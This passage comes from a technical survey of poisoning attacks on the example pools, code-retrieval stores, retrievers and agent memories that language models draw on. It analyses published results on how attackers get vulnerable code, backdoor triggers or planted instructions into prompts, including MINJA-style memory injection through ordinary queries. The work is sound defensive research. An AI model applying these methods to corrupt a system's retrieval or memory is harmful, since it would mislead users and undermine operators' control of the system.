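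If 5% of a pool consists of reviews built around a negation, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", an attacker needs an amplification ratio of 15 to fill three quarters of a prompt with them. Retrieval by plain word matching may not prevent this. When Qiu and colleagues ranked the edited reviews with BM25, the top eight matched the top eight originals 93% of the time on average, so the retriever hardly distinguished edited reviews from originals.

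The pool would still have to contain enough such examples, and Qiu and colleagues wrote theirs instead of finding them. The largest recent models also lost little or no performance in these tests. The evidence that an attacker could do serious harm by selection alone is therefore strongest for small or older models.

### The order of the examples

A selector often also decides the order of the examples. In another test, Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 reviews. Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the edited reviews were in random positions and 58.1% when they came last, nearest the query. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest when they came first (85.2%, compared with 92.8% when they came last), so an attacker would need to know which model was in use.

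*PEARL* (2025) reports an attack that only reorders the demonstrations and has a success rate of nearly 80% on LLaMA-3.

High rates from this kind of search need careful reading because they reflect the worst case found. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, reordered the answer options of multiple-choice questions until the model made a mistake. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.7% to 33.2%. But a majority vote over all the orders gave 65.4%, so a typical order did no harm.

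Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error on each order, the search would find an error on 71% of questions. The search also requires the correct answer, because it stops when the model gets the question wrong. An attacker who can try many selections for each query has the same advantage, but one who must steer the selector in advance does not.

### How an entry can earn a high influence score

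Influence-based selectors would seem to protect against harmful examples, because they choose the ones expected to improve accuracy. Vinay M.S. and colleagues use their small classifier to score each example z against a validation set V:

$$\text{Inf}(z, V) = \left[\frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \nabla_\theta L(v) \right]^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

L is the classifier's loss, θ is its parameters, and H is the curvature of the loss around those parameters. An example scores high when giving it more weight in training would lower the loss on the validation questions.

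A simpler classifier makes the weak points easier to see. For logistic regression with two labels, leaving out H, the score becomes

$$\text{Inf}(z, V) \approx \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} (p_v - y_v)(p_z - y_z)\; x_v \cdot x_z$$

where x is an embedding, y is the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and p is the predicted probability of "positive". Each validation question contributes the product of two errors and a similarity.

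Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.2 to a positive validation review, an error of −0.8. A similar positive review in the pool, also with p = 0.2, contributes 0.64 times the similarity between the two. An easy positive review with p = 0.95 contributes only 0.04 times its similarity to the validation review. If someone relabels the hard pool review "negative", its contribution becomes −0.16 times the similarity.

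The formula therefore penalises false labels near the validation questions, but a clean-label attacker could still exploit it in several ways. An attacker who knows the validation set could copy a question that the classifier gets wrong and attach the correct label. They could also take a high-scoring review and add a trigger whose contribution to the embedding is orthogonal to the embedding of every validation question. The similarities would not change, so the score would stay about the same if the trigger hardly affected the classifier's prediction. With fixed demonstrations, such an entry would appear in every prompt.

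Unusual examples may also have an advantage. Vinay M.S. and colleagues expect examples in sparse regions of the embedding space to score higher because few others can replace them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) presents an Outlier Attack that exploits a similar effect in systems that pay contributors according to how much their data helped a model. The attack raised the attackers' share of payments to between 185% and 644% of its original level, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

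An attacker can also target the scoring program, which requires no change to the pool. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes an attacker who is responsible for computing the scores and secretly trains a different model to do it. This model's test accuracy is indistinguishable from the original's, but it gives chosen examples the scores the attacker wants. The paper applies this to data pricing and fairness. In a demonstration selector, the same method could change which genuine examples are selected for the prompt.

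### Influence-based selection on corrupted data

In *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the pools of four two-label tasks, then compared ways of choosing demonstrations for Llama-2-13B. The figures below are averages over the tasks.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% |
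| Similarity alone | 74.1–74.4% |
| Similarity, after removing a random 10% of the pool | 72.8–73.7% |
| Similarity, after removing 10% by influence | 72.9–73.8% |
| Influence and similarity, weighted equally | 76.5–77.4% |

Influence scores were good at finding the false labels. Among the 100 most suspicious examples, 54% to 96% were mislabelled, depending on the task and how the scores were calculated, compared with 20% in the whole pool. But removing suspicious examples worked no better than removing random ones. Askari and colleagues suggest that some of the removed examples were useful despite their labels. Removing 10% of the pool also leaves at least half of the false labels in place, so their share falls to 11% at best.

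Combining the two scores helped by two to three points, but the benefit depends on how they are weighted. With a different weight, one version scored 56.6% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, compared with 70.4% for random selection.

Random errors are also easier to handle than deliberate ones. Askari and colleagues rescale the similarity and influence scores to run from 0 to 1 across the pool before adding them, so a single extreme score can strongly affect the ranking. If influence scores run from −10 to 10 and an attacker adds one decoy that scores −1,000, every other entry's rescaled influence score lies between 0.98 and 1. Influence then hardly affects the ranking, and mislabelled entries are ranked almost entirely by similarity. An entry with an extremely high influence score would instead rank near the top for almost every query, becoming a hub. Nobody appears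 to have tested either attack.

In another experiment, Askari and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to study backdoors in film-review data. ASR is the share of reviews that the model gives the attacker's label, counting only reviews whose true label is different.

| Demonstrations | ASR, added sentence | ASR, changed writing style |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Five from a clean film-review set | 69.4% | 32.0% |
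| Chosen by influence and similarity from a broader pool | 58.2% | 10.9% |

The description doesn't make clear whether the backdoor is in the model or in the pool. An ASR of 69% with clean demonstrations suggests it is in the model. In that case, the result shows that well-chosen demonstrations can weaken an existing backdoor, but it isn't evidence that influence scores keep poisoned entries out of a prompt.

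### Attacks on learned selectors

No published attack appears to target a learned demonstration selector directly. The nearest evidence comes from selectors that choose data for training.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who contributes 9–10% of a pool of fine-tuning records. A selector scores the records and keeps the top 15% of the pool. For each instruction, the supplier generates several harmful records, scores them with a copy of the selector and submits the highest-scoring one. In one test, the harmful records teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

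Against LESS, an influence-based selector, adapting the records raised the amplification ratio from 1.85 to 5.18. The highest possible ratio is 6.67, because the selector keeps 15% of the pool. LESS kept about 78% of the adapted records, compared with 28% of the unadapted ones, and the adapted records made up about half of the training data. The fine-tuned model refused 19% of harmless requests, compared with 1% when the same records went through random selection.

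Other selectors resisted some attacks and amplified others. DEITA, which scores quality, had a ratio of 0.93 for the refusal records but 6.67 for insecure code, where it kept every poisoned record. IFD, which scores difficulty, had a ratio of 6.07 for the refusal records and 0 for insecure code. Testing a selector against one kind of poison therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

Two other papers support this. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) optimises harmful records to survive quality filters, and these records weakened the target models' safety even after filters had removed 90% of the data. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), a selector that prefers uncertain images picked up to 81% of the poisoned images in the first training epoch, while random selection picked about 1%.

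A demonstration selector keeps a much smaller share of its pool than any of these. Taking eight examples from a pool of 10,000 keeps 0.08%, while the selectors Ren and colleagues tested kept 2–40%. An attacker's entries would have to score higher than almost every genuine entry, but eight that did would fill the prompt.

Their defence could carry over more easily. It ranks the pool with two selectors that tend to disagree and judges each record by the worse of its two ranks, so a high score from one can't make up for a low score from the other. This reduced the ratio from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. A demonstration selector could combine influence and similarity in the same way instead of averaging them. Because the rule uses ranks, a decoy with an extreme score could not compress the other scores. An attacker could still try to write entries that rank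 well on both measures. Ren and colleagues tested an attacker who picks the best of up to 32 candidates by the combined rule, which raised the ratio for false facts only from 0.44 to 0.56. They did not test one who writes new candidates to rank well with both selectors.

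## Poisoned example stores for code generation

A programming assistant may lack information about which libraries a project uses or how its code is usually written. Retrieval-augmented code generation addresses this by searching a store of existing code for functions similar to the request and putting them in the prompt as examples. Operators often fill these stores from public sources such as GitHub, where anyone can contribute.

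An attacker can contribute a function that works but has a security flaw. A request usually describes only what the code should do, so the safe and vulnerable versions of a function can match it about equally well. Code retrievers often compare the request with the demonstration's answer, which is the code itself, but the two versions may differ by a single check, which changes little of the text.

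### Insecure code without an attack

Models also write insecure code without any poisoning. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of their outputs.

Newer models have the same problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of tasks, but also passed the security tests on only 16% to 25%. Every agent therefore wrote working but insecure code for at least 48% of the tasks.

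The researchers chose tasks in which a known flaw was possible, so these rates don't apply to code in general. But a vulnerability rate measured under attack is hard to interpret without the rate for the same tasks with a clean pool.

### One vulnerable function among 12,000

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 12,053 functions from open-source projects in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one. The fixed versions formed the clean pool, and the requests described the same functions, so the pool held a safe answer to every request.

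In the first scenario, the attacker knows the request but not the retriever. The attacker uses a separate embedding model to find the vulnerable functions most similar to the request and adds one to nine of them to the pool. The system then retrieves one example using either BM25 or the embedding model JINA. The table shows the share of generated code that was vulnerable.

| | JINA, clean | JINA, 1 poisoned | JINA, 9 poisoned | BM25, clean | BM25, 1 poisoned | BM25, 9 poisoned |
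|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| Prompt share | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. That figure is the total share of vulnerable code from CodeLlama with JINA. With a clean pool, 29% was already vulnerable, so the poisoned example added 19 percentage points.

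One poisoned entry among 12,054 is a poison rate of 0.008%. With JINA, that entry filled 38% of the example slots, an amplification ratio of about 4,600. The vulnerable example raised the vulnerability rate by 42 to 50 points in the prompts that contained it, assuming the poisoning did not change results for the other prompts.

The 38% also supports the idea that safe and vulnerable versions match a request about equally well. In a separate test, JINA ranked the right function first for 79% of requests. If the vulnerable version outranked the fixed version half the time, it would come first for about 40% of requests, close to the measured 38%.

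Lin and colleagues suggest that a system could use the second-best match or choose at random among the best few, but they did not test either idea. If the two versions rank about equally, the second-best match would be the vulnerable one about as often as the best match is.

BM25 helped the attacker much less, but largely because it is poor at finding code. It ranked the right function first for only 14% of requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of GPT-4o's output to the reference code was 0.18 with BM25 and 0.75 with JINA. An operator who switched to BM25 for protection would lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

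### How far to trust the vulnerability rates

A language model judged whether the generated code was vulnerable. It summarised the cause of each known vulnerability from its patch, then checked the new code for that pattern. When Lin and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, it was right 79% to 82% of the time. Their figures imply that it flagged 12% to 18% of the fixed functions as vulnerable, so part of the vulnerability rate measured with a clean pool may be false alarms. Such errors also tend to shrink the measured difference between a clean and a poisoned pool, so the real effect of poisoning could be larger.

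With BM25 and nine poisoned entries, only about 7% of prompts contained a poisoned example, yet Llama-3's vulnerability rate rose by 11 points. Each prompt had just one example, so the poisoned ones can account for at most about seven of those points. Random variation should nearly cancel out over 12,053 requests, and the paper doesn't explain the excess. The small effects with BM25 are therefore less reliable than the large ones with JINA.

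### An attacker who cannot see the request

In the second scenario, the attacker knows the pool but not the requests. The attacker groups the pool's functions by similarity and picks those nearest the centre of each group, since typical functions should suit many requests. For each function picked, the attacker adds the most similar vulnerable function to the pool. The table shows results for JINA, and the poison rate is the poisoned share of the enlarged pool.

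| Functions added, relative to the clean pool | Poison rate | Prompt share | Amplification ratio | Vulnerable code, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | 9% | 0.54 | 36% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 27% | 0.72 | 44% |
| 100% | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 52% |

The ratio is below 1 throughout, so drawing examples at random would have put more poison into the prompts. Without knowing the request, the attacker needed thousands of entries to match what one entry achieved when the request was known.

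The prompt share also grows almost in proportion to the number of functions added. Adding functions equal to 20% of the pool's size gives about a fifth of the prompt share that adding 100% does. This is expected if each vulnerable function competes only for the request that its fixed version answers. Choosing typical functions apparently created few hubs, if any.

This attack was unusually hard because the pool contained the exact safe answer to every request. A real store would often lack one, so a vulnerable function that is only roughly relevant would be more likely to be retrieved.

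### More examples and closer examples

Lin and colleagues also compared one example per prompt with three, using five poisoned entries per request in the first scenario. With JINA, the average vulnerability rate rose from 46% to 49%, and the prompt share from 41% to 44%. Llama-3 had the largest increase, from 37% to 42%. With BM25, the average rose only from 33% to 34%.

The increase is small considering how many more prompts must have contained poison. At a prompt share of 44%, the three examples include an average of 1.3 vulnerable functions. Many of these prompts probably also contained the fixed version of the requested function, which may have offset some of the harm. The paper doesn't report results separately for prompts that contained both.

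The study also concludes that models copy flaws more when the example is closer to the request. The figures below are averages over the four models in the first scenario, with both retrievers combined.

| Similarity of example to request | Vulnerable code | Prompt share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 28% | 8% |
| 20–40% | 32% | 9% |
| 40–60% | 35% | 14% |
| 60–80% | 42% | 28% |
| 80–100% | 53% | 42% |

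Closer examples were also more likely to be poisoned, because the attacker had chosen the poisoned ones for their similarity to the request. The share of prompts containing a vulnerable example differs by 34 points between the bottom and top rows. If a vulnerable example adds 42 to 50 points wherever it appears, that difference explains 14 to 17 points of the 25-point rise in the vulnerability rate. The remaining 8 to 11 points could come from the model copying similar examples more closely, or from differences between the requests in each group. The results are clear evidence that similarity helps a vulnerable example get selected, but weaker evidence that it makes the model copy the flaw.

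Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about copying in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They tested current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which choose for themselves which existing code to read. They gave the agents the same task in two versions of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was.

On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, the agents' share of secure implementations was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the repository was insecure. In a second test, the agents built new web applications next to unrelated ones. When the neighbouring applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was only 3.4% lower than with no neighbouring applications. Neighbouring applications made little difference when they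 had kinds of flaw that could not occur in the new one.

The two tests differ in more than the relevance of the existing code, so the gap between 35.4 and 3.4 can't be attributed to relevance alone. Still, the results fit the view that agents copy a flaw mainly from code similar to what they are asked to write. Security warnings reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it, and instructions to follow the existing style increased it.

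The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When asked to review their vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain why they wrote it, they cited code elsewhere in the repository in 76.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate poisoning, but they expect it to exploit the same mechanism.

### CodePoisonRAG

The attacker in Lin and colleagues' study could use only existing vulnerable functions. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) instead starts with safe functions and adds a chosen class of flaw to each, such as SQL injection, path traversal or buffer overflow. It keeps each function's purpose and adds a comment falsely claiming that the code is safe. Its attacker expects a certain kind of request but cannot access the pool, the retriever or the answering model.

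Researchers made 85 poisoned snippets, 65 in Java and 20 in C, and added them to a pool of 12,053 benign entries. The system retrieved examples with JINA, reranked them with a second model, and put three in each prompt. For all 85 matching requests, the poisoned snippet was among the three.

The poison rate is 85 in 12,138, or 0.70%. At least one of the three examples in each prompt was poisoned, so the prompt share is at least 33% and the amplification ratio is at least 48. The paper doesn't report how many prompts contained a second poisoned snippet. Only one snippet was written for each request. Counting that snippet alone gives a poison rate of 0.008% and a ratio of about 4,000, the maximum for a single entry when prompts hold three examples.

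A language model judged whether the generated code contained the intended flaw. The last row is for CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

| Outputs with the intended flaw, out of 85 | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign counterparts in place of poison | Not tested | 25 | Not tested |
| Poisoned snippets | 68 | 79 | 68 |
| Poisoned snippets, with CodeGuarder | 34 | 60 | 51 |

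Poisoning raised the rate for Code Llama from 29% to 93%. The effect varied by type of flaw, with code injection rising from one case in ten to all ten and unsafe deserialisation rising only from three to five. The false safety comments contributed little, since 77 of the 85 attacks worked without them.

The control may differ from the attack by more than the flaw. Qwen's outputs scored 0.594 for similarity to the poisoned snippets but only 0.169 for similarity to the benign originals. If the two versions differed by only a check or two, the scores should be close. The poisoned snippets were probably rewritten more heavily than the paper's examples suggest, and they may also have matched the requests better.

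The rates also depend on the judge. Without a defence, a second, smaller judge found the intended flaw in all of Qwen's outputs, while the main judge found it in 80%. With CodeGuarder, the figures were 61% and 40%. The paper has no control with CodeGuarder and a clean pool, so it is unclear how many of the remaining flaws came from the poison.

The attacker did not need to know the exact wording of a request. After Gadey and colleagues paraphrased all 85 requests, the system still retrieved every matching snippet, and Code Llama produced the flaw in 78 cases. They also tried 50 requests from another benchmark, which the snippets were not written for. A poisoned snippet ended up in the prompt for eight of these requests, and six of the eight outputs were vulnerable.

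Eight in 50 is 16%, compared with about 2% for a random draw of three examples. The amplification ratio is at least 7.6, whereas the blind attacker's ratio in Lin and colleagues' study stayed below 1. One likely reason for the difference is that the pool had no exact safe answer to these 50 requests. The requests also involved the same classes of flaw as the snippets, so they may have been closer to the poison than ordinary requests.

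Poisoned documentation, like a vulnerable function, could affect a code assistant. In *ImportSnare* (2025), the attacker uploads a malicious software package to a public repository and plants documentation that recommends the package.

### Retrievers with a backdoor

An attacker can also tamper with the retriever, which developers often download ready-made from a public site. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a retriever with a backdoor. The researchers trained a retriever to associate a common word in requests with an unusual variable name in code. The attacker then adds vulnerable functions containing that name to the pool. Users include the common word in their requests anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to influence what they write.

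Li and colleagues tested three such words, each found in 6% to 8% of requests. With ten poisoned functions in a pool of about 22,000, at least one ranked in the top five for 37% to 51% of the targeted requests and in the top ten for 51% to 66%. With two earlier backdoor methods, the top-five rate was less than 4%. The system put ten examples in each prompt, so the amplification ratio for targeted requests was at least 110 to 150.

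Whether the attacker knew the pool's contents made no consistent difference. The number of poisoned functions mattered more. For one of the words, a single function reached the top ten for 19% of targeted requests, and 100 functions did so for over 90%.

Between 29% and 41% of GPT-4o's code was vulnerable under attack, compared with 18% in the test without an attack. That 18% may be too low as a baseline, because 21% to 26% of the model's code was vulnerable in tests of one of the earlier methods, which got poisoned functions into the top ten for at most 4% of targeted requests. Compared with those tests, the new attack increased the share of vulnerable code by about 5 to 21 percentage points.

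The backdoored retriever worked at least as well as a clean one on requests without the chosen word, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. But the attack requires more access than pool poisoning, because the operator has to install the attacker's retriever.

### Demonstrations that arrive already poisoned

*Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents the DICE attack, which gives the attacker even more control. A developer uses an outside tool that chooses demonstrations for each query. The tool normally supplies good ones, but when it detects certain names in the code, it renames variables in the demonstrations to mislead the model, leaving their answers correct.

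The search tries replacement names, checks how the model's output changes, and stops when the answer flips. One task was defect detection, in which a model classifies a C function as vulnerable or not. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Demonstrations | CodeLlama-7B, before | CodeLlama-7B, after | StarChat-β, before | StarChat-β, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | | 49.5% | |
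| 1 | 58.4% | 44.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 37.9% | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 25.8% | 60.3% | 14.6% |

With five demonstrations, accuracy fell by an average of 42.14 percentage points (the paper reports this as 42.14%). Both models were far less accurate than with no demonstrations.

Extra demonstrations increased the damage because the attacker could edit all of them. They also made the search longer. The attack needed about four CodeLlama queries per successful flip with one demonstration and about 250 with five.

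DICE edits the examples after selection and tailors them to a known query. These losses therefore overstate what the same edits could do from inside a pool, as with the other attacks that edit a prompt directly. DICE also calls for different precautions than pool poisoning, because checking the pool would not reveal changes that a tool makes after selection.

Ge and colleagues also tested a version closer to pool poisoning. They used CodeLlama to find one set of edits that worked across several queries, then gave the edited demonstrations to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo for a different task, describing code in words. Quality scores fell by 3% to 24%. The demonstrations still went straight into the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether a retriever would select them.

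## Agent memories as demonstration pools

People assembled most of the pools described so far, but many agents build their own. Such an agent retrieves similar past tasks as demonstrations, imitates them, and then saves the new task with the steps it took. Its output can then become a demonstration for later tasks.

The attacker in AgentPoison wrote directly to this kind of memory. Attackers may not need direct access, because anyone who can give the agent a task, or a document to read during one, has some influence over what it stores. If the agent imitates a bad record, it can also produce another one.

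### The loop without an attacker

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this loop in three agents running GPT-4o-mini. Each started with 100 or 180 records and worked through more than a thousand tasks under one of four storage rules. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network traffic |
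|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every task did worse than agents that stored nothing new. The more closely a retrieved request matched the current one, the more closely the agent's output matched the stored output, including its mistakes. To isolate the effect of those mistakes, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time both when the agent stored every task and when a language model chose what to store.

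The best rule relies on correct answers, which an operator seldom has. A language model can be used in their place, but it works less well. When the model also decided which old records to delete, accuracy on network traffic fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Some agents also derive general rules from their records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake can then persist after its source is gone. A faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent stores those actions, and it later derives the same rule from them. Deleting the first rule leaves the stored actions and the later rule in place.

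The study compared several memory designs on three benchmarks with three models, again without an attacker. Average success was 59.9% when the agent derived fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it, compared with 53.5% when it kept only records of its actions, 49.0% when it kept only rules and 49.3% when it kept both records and rules. The evidence that old errors cause new ones is weaker, because the study found only an association between earlier and later faulty rules.

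### MemoryGraft

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted records of false successes in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. The memory held 100 ordinary records and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned records recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, for common tasks and labelled the shortcuts safe. For each request, the agent took the top three records by BM25 and the top three by embedding similarity, and used every record on either list.

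Over 12 test requests, retrieval returned 48 records, 23 of them poisoned. The poison rate is 9.1% and the prompt share is 47.9%, so the amplification ratio is about 5.3. The highest possible ratio for this pool is 11. Random draws would have returned about four poisoned records.

Srivastava and He argue that combining the two lists helps the attacker, because a poisoned record needs to rank highly on only one. This does make it easier to get at least one poisoned record into the prompt. But the second list can also add genuine records, so the share of poisoned records in the prompt could rise or fall, and the paper gives no results for either retriever alone. Each list had three records, but combining them gave only four per request on average, so about two records were on both lists.

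The researchers wrote the 12 requests themselves, and several involve the same kinds of work as the poisoned records, such as checking data formats and anonymising data. A broader sample of requests might give a lower ratio.

The experiment measured only retrieval. The abstract says that the agent adopts the unsafe patterns, but the paper reports no count of unsafe actions. Xiong and colleagues' results make some imitation likely, but GPT-4o may have ignored many of the shortcuts.

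The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documents. The attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary documentation but contains code that builds a memory with all 110 records and saves it where later sessions will load it. Such code could already do harm directly, for example by copying files. The poisoned memory mainly adds persistence, since it remains after the document is gone.

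The attacker in this experiment also supplied the genuine records, and so chose the poison rate. The poisoned records bypassed the usual loop because the agent never performed the tasks they describe. Running such code in a sandbox with no access to the memory would block this route.

### MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary queries and is designed for agents whose users share one memory. The attacker wants the agent to treat any request about one item, such as a patient's records, as a request about a different item.

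The attacker first asks normal questions about the victim item, adding text that leads the agent to reason its way to a different item. The agent stores each question with this reasoning. The attacker then repeats the questions with less and less of the added text. The agent keeps producing the false reasoning because it now retrieves its own poisoned records as demonstrations. Its memory then contains ordinary-looking questions paired with false reasoning, and a real user's question about the victim item can retrieve them.

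In the table, "poisoned" is the share of attack queries that led the agent to produce the intended reasoning, and ASR is the share of later test queries about the victim item that did the same.

| Agent and task | Model | Poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patient records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
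| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| QA Agent, exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| QA Agent, exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages of 98.2% and 76.8% come from small memories with a lot of poison. Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary ones, or 10 with 30 for the exam questions. The poison rate is about 22–25% if only the final version of each attack query is counted, and it is probably higher because the agents can also store the longer versions. Poisoned records filled about 1.8 of the five demonstration places even for exam questions unrelated to the attack. MINJA shows that an attacker can create poisoned entries without write access, but it doesn't show that a few would be enough in a large memory.

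Adding more genuine records to the memory sometimes weakened the attack. On patient records, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary queries to 31.1% with 100, but on medications and shopping it stayed above 80%. None of the ordinary queries mentioned the victim item, so the retriever had no genuine record about it to choose. A patient with a real history in the memory might be harder to target.

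The shopping agent stores only tasks that satisfied the user, but here the attacker is the user and can approve the poisoned result. Selective storage, which worked well for Xiong and colleagues, offers little protection if the person who submitted the task also judges it.

GPT-4o did not detect the attack queries reliably. With a prompt written for the attack on health records, it flagged 261 of 270 attack queries on health-record tasks but none of the 225 on the other agents. With a general prompt, it flagged 82 of those 225, but also 34 of 50 ordinary queries about patient records. Giving each user a separate memory would be a stronger defence, although an attacker who took over an account could still poison its memory.

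### Stored examples and stored commands

A demonstration affects the answer because the model imitates it. Memories can also hold facts, which affect the answer if the model treats them as true, and instructions, which affect it if the model follows them. MINJA's records are examples to imitate, but their reasoning also starts with a false claim about the victim item, and the model may simply treat that claim as true.

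*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a command in an agent's memory. The attacker sends the agent one message, which the memory system stores. Part of the message covers a topic broadly enough for the system to retrieve it for later questions on that topic. The rest is a short string, optimised to make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen, wherever the string appears in a long prompt.

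On the memory system MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the message for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. When it did, the model gave the chosen answer 76.6% of the time. The paper's combined success rate is 35.6%, which matches the average of the three retrieval rates multiplied by 76.6%. Over the first fifty questions, success would be closer to 27%. On another system, MemGPT, the success rate was 18.1%.

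The attacker does not need to know anything about the retriever but must be able to inspect the answering model. A string optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 never worked on the 3- or 14-billion versions. Optimising it on two sizes at once raised its success after retrieval to 36.8% on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version.

InjecMEM depends on the memory keeping the original text. A system that rewrites messages before storing them could break the string, whereas a false procedure might survive because it works through its meaning.

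### Where poison gets lost

Two studies of newer models measure storage, retrieval and later behaviour separately. Both plant instructions or facts, so their results for later behaviour don't apply directly to demonstrations, but their storage and retrieval results are still useful.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious instruction to a tool's output during an agent's first task, then tracked it through later tasks. The agent ran GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems. In the table, "stored" is a share of task sequences, and the other columns are shares of all later tasks. The last column shows results for instructions that a language model had repeatedly revised to suit each memory system.

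| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Mem0 and Graphiti resisted the first version about equally well, but for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step lost the instruction in about four in ten sequences. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction, but its search returns facts about relations and often left the instruction out. On every system, the agent acted on the first version in less than a quarter of the tasks where it retrieved it.

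MemoryDojo also gives direct evidence that poison gets stored again. Among the tasks that retrieved the first version, 18–40% retrieved a copy or rewritten entry that the system had created after the original write, compared with 37–63% for the revised version. An operator who deleted only the original entry would leave these later entries in place.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues loaded an average of 48 harmless conversations before the first task and mixed tasks from different applications, the agent retrieved the attacker's instruction in 5–44% of later tasks and acted on it in 0–5%. With Letta, it never acted on the instruction. Rare failures can still add up over a long sequence of tasks. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5% of tasks but did so at least once in 45% of sequences.

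In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to make assistants save false memories about their users. They tested six models that were current in May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the assistant itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false preferences and similar memories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of memories meant to change an agent's actions, while the other models stored 67–97%.

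The researchers tested the later steps by putting the false memories into a shared memory and starting new conversations. The table shows the range across models.

| | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences, retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| False preferences, used once in the prompt | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent actions, retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent actions, used once in the prompt | 60–89% | 6–17% |

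Across all three steps, the attack succeeded on 41–74% of related requests involving preferences and 3–66% of those involving agent actions. It succeeded on at most 5% of unrelated requests. As with demonstrations, a false memory does most of its harm when the query is similar to it.

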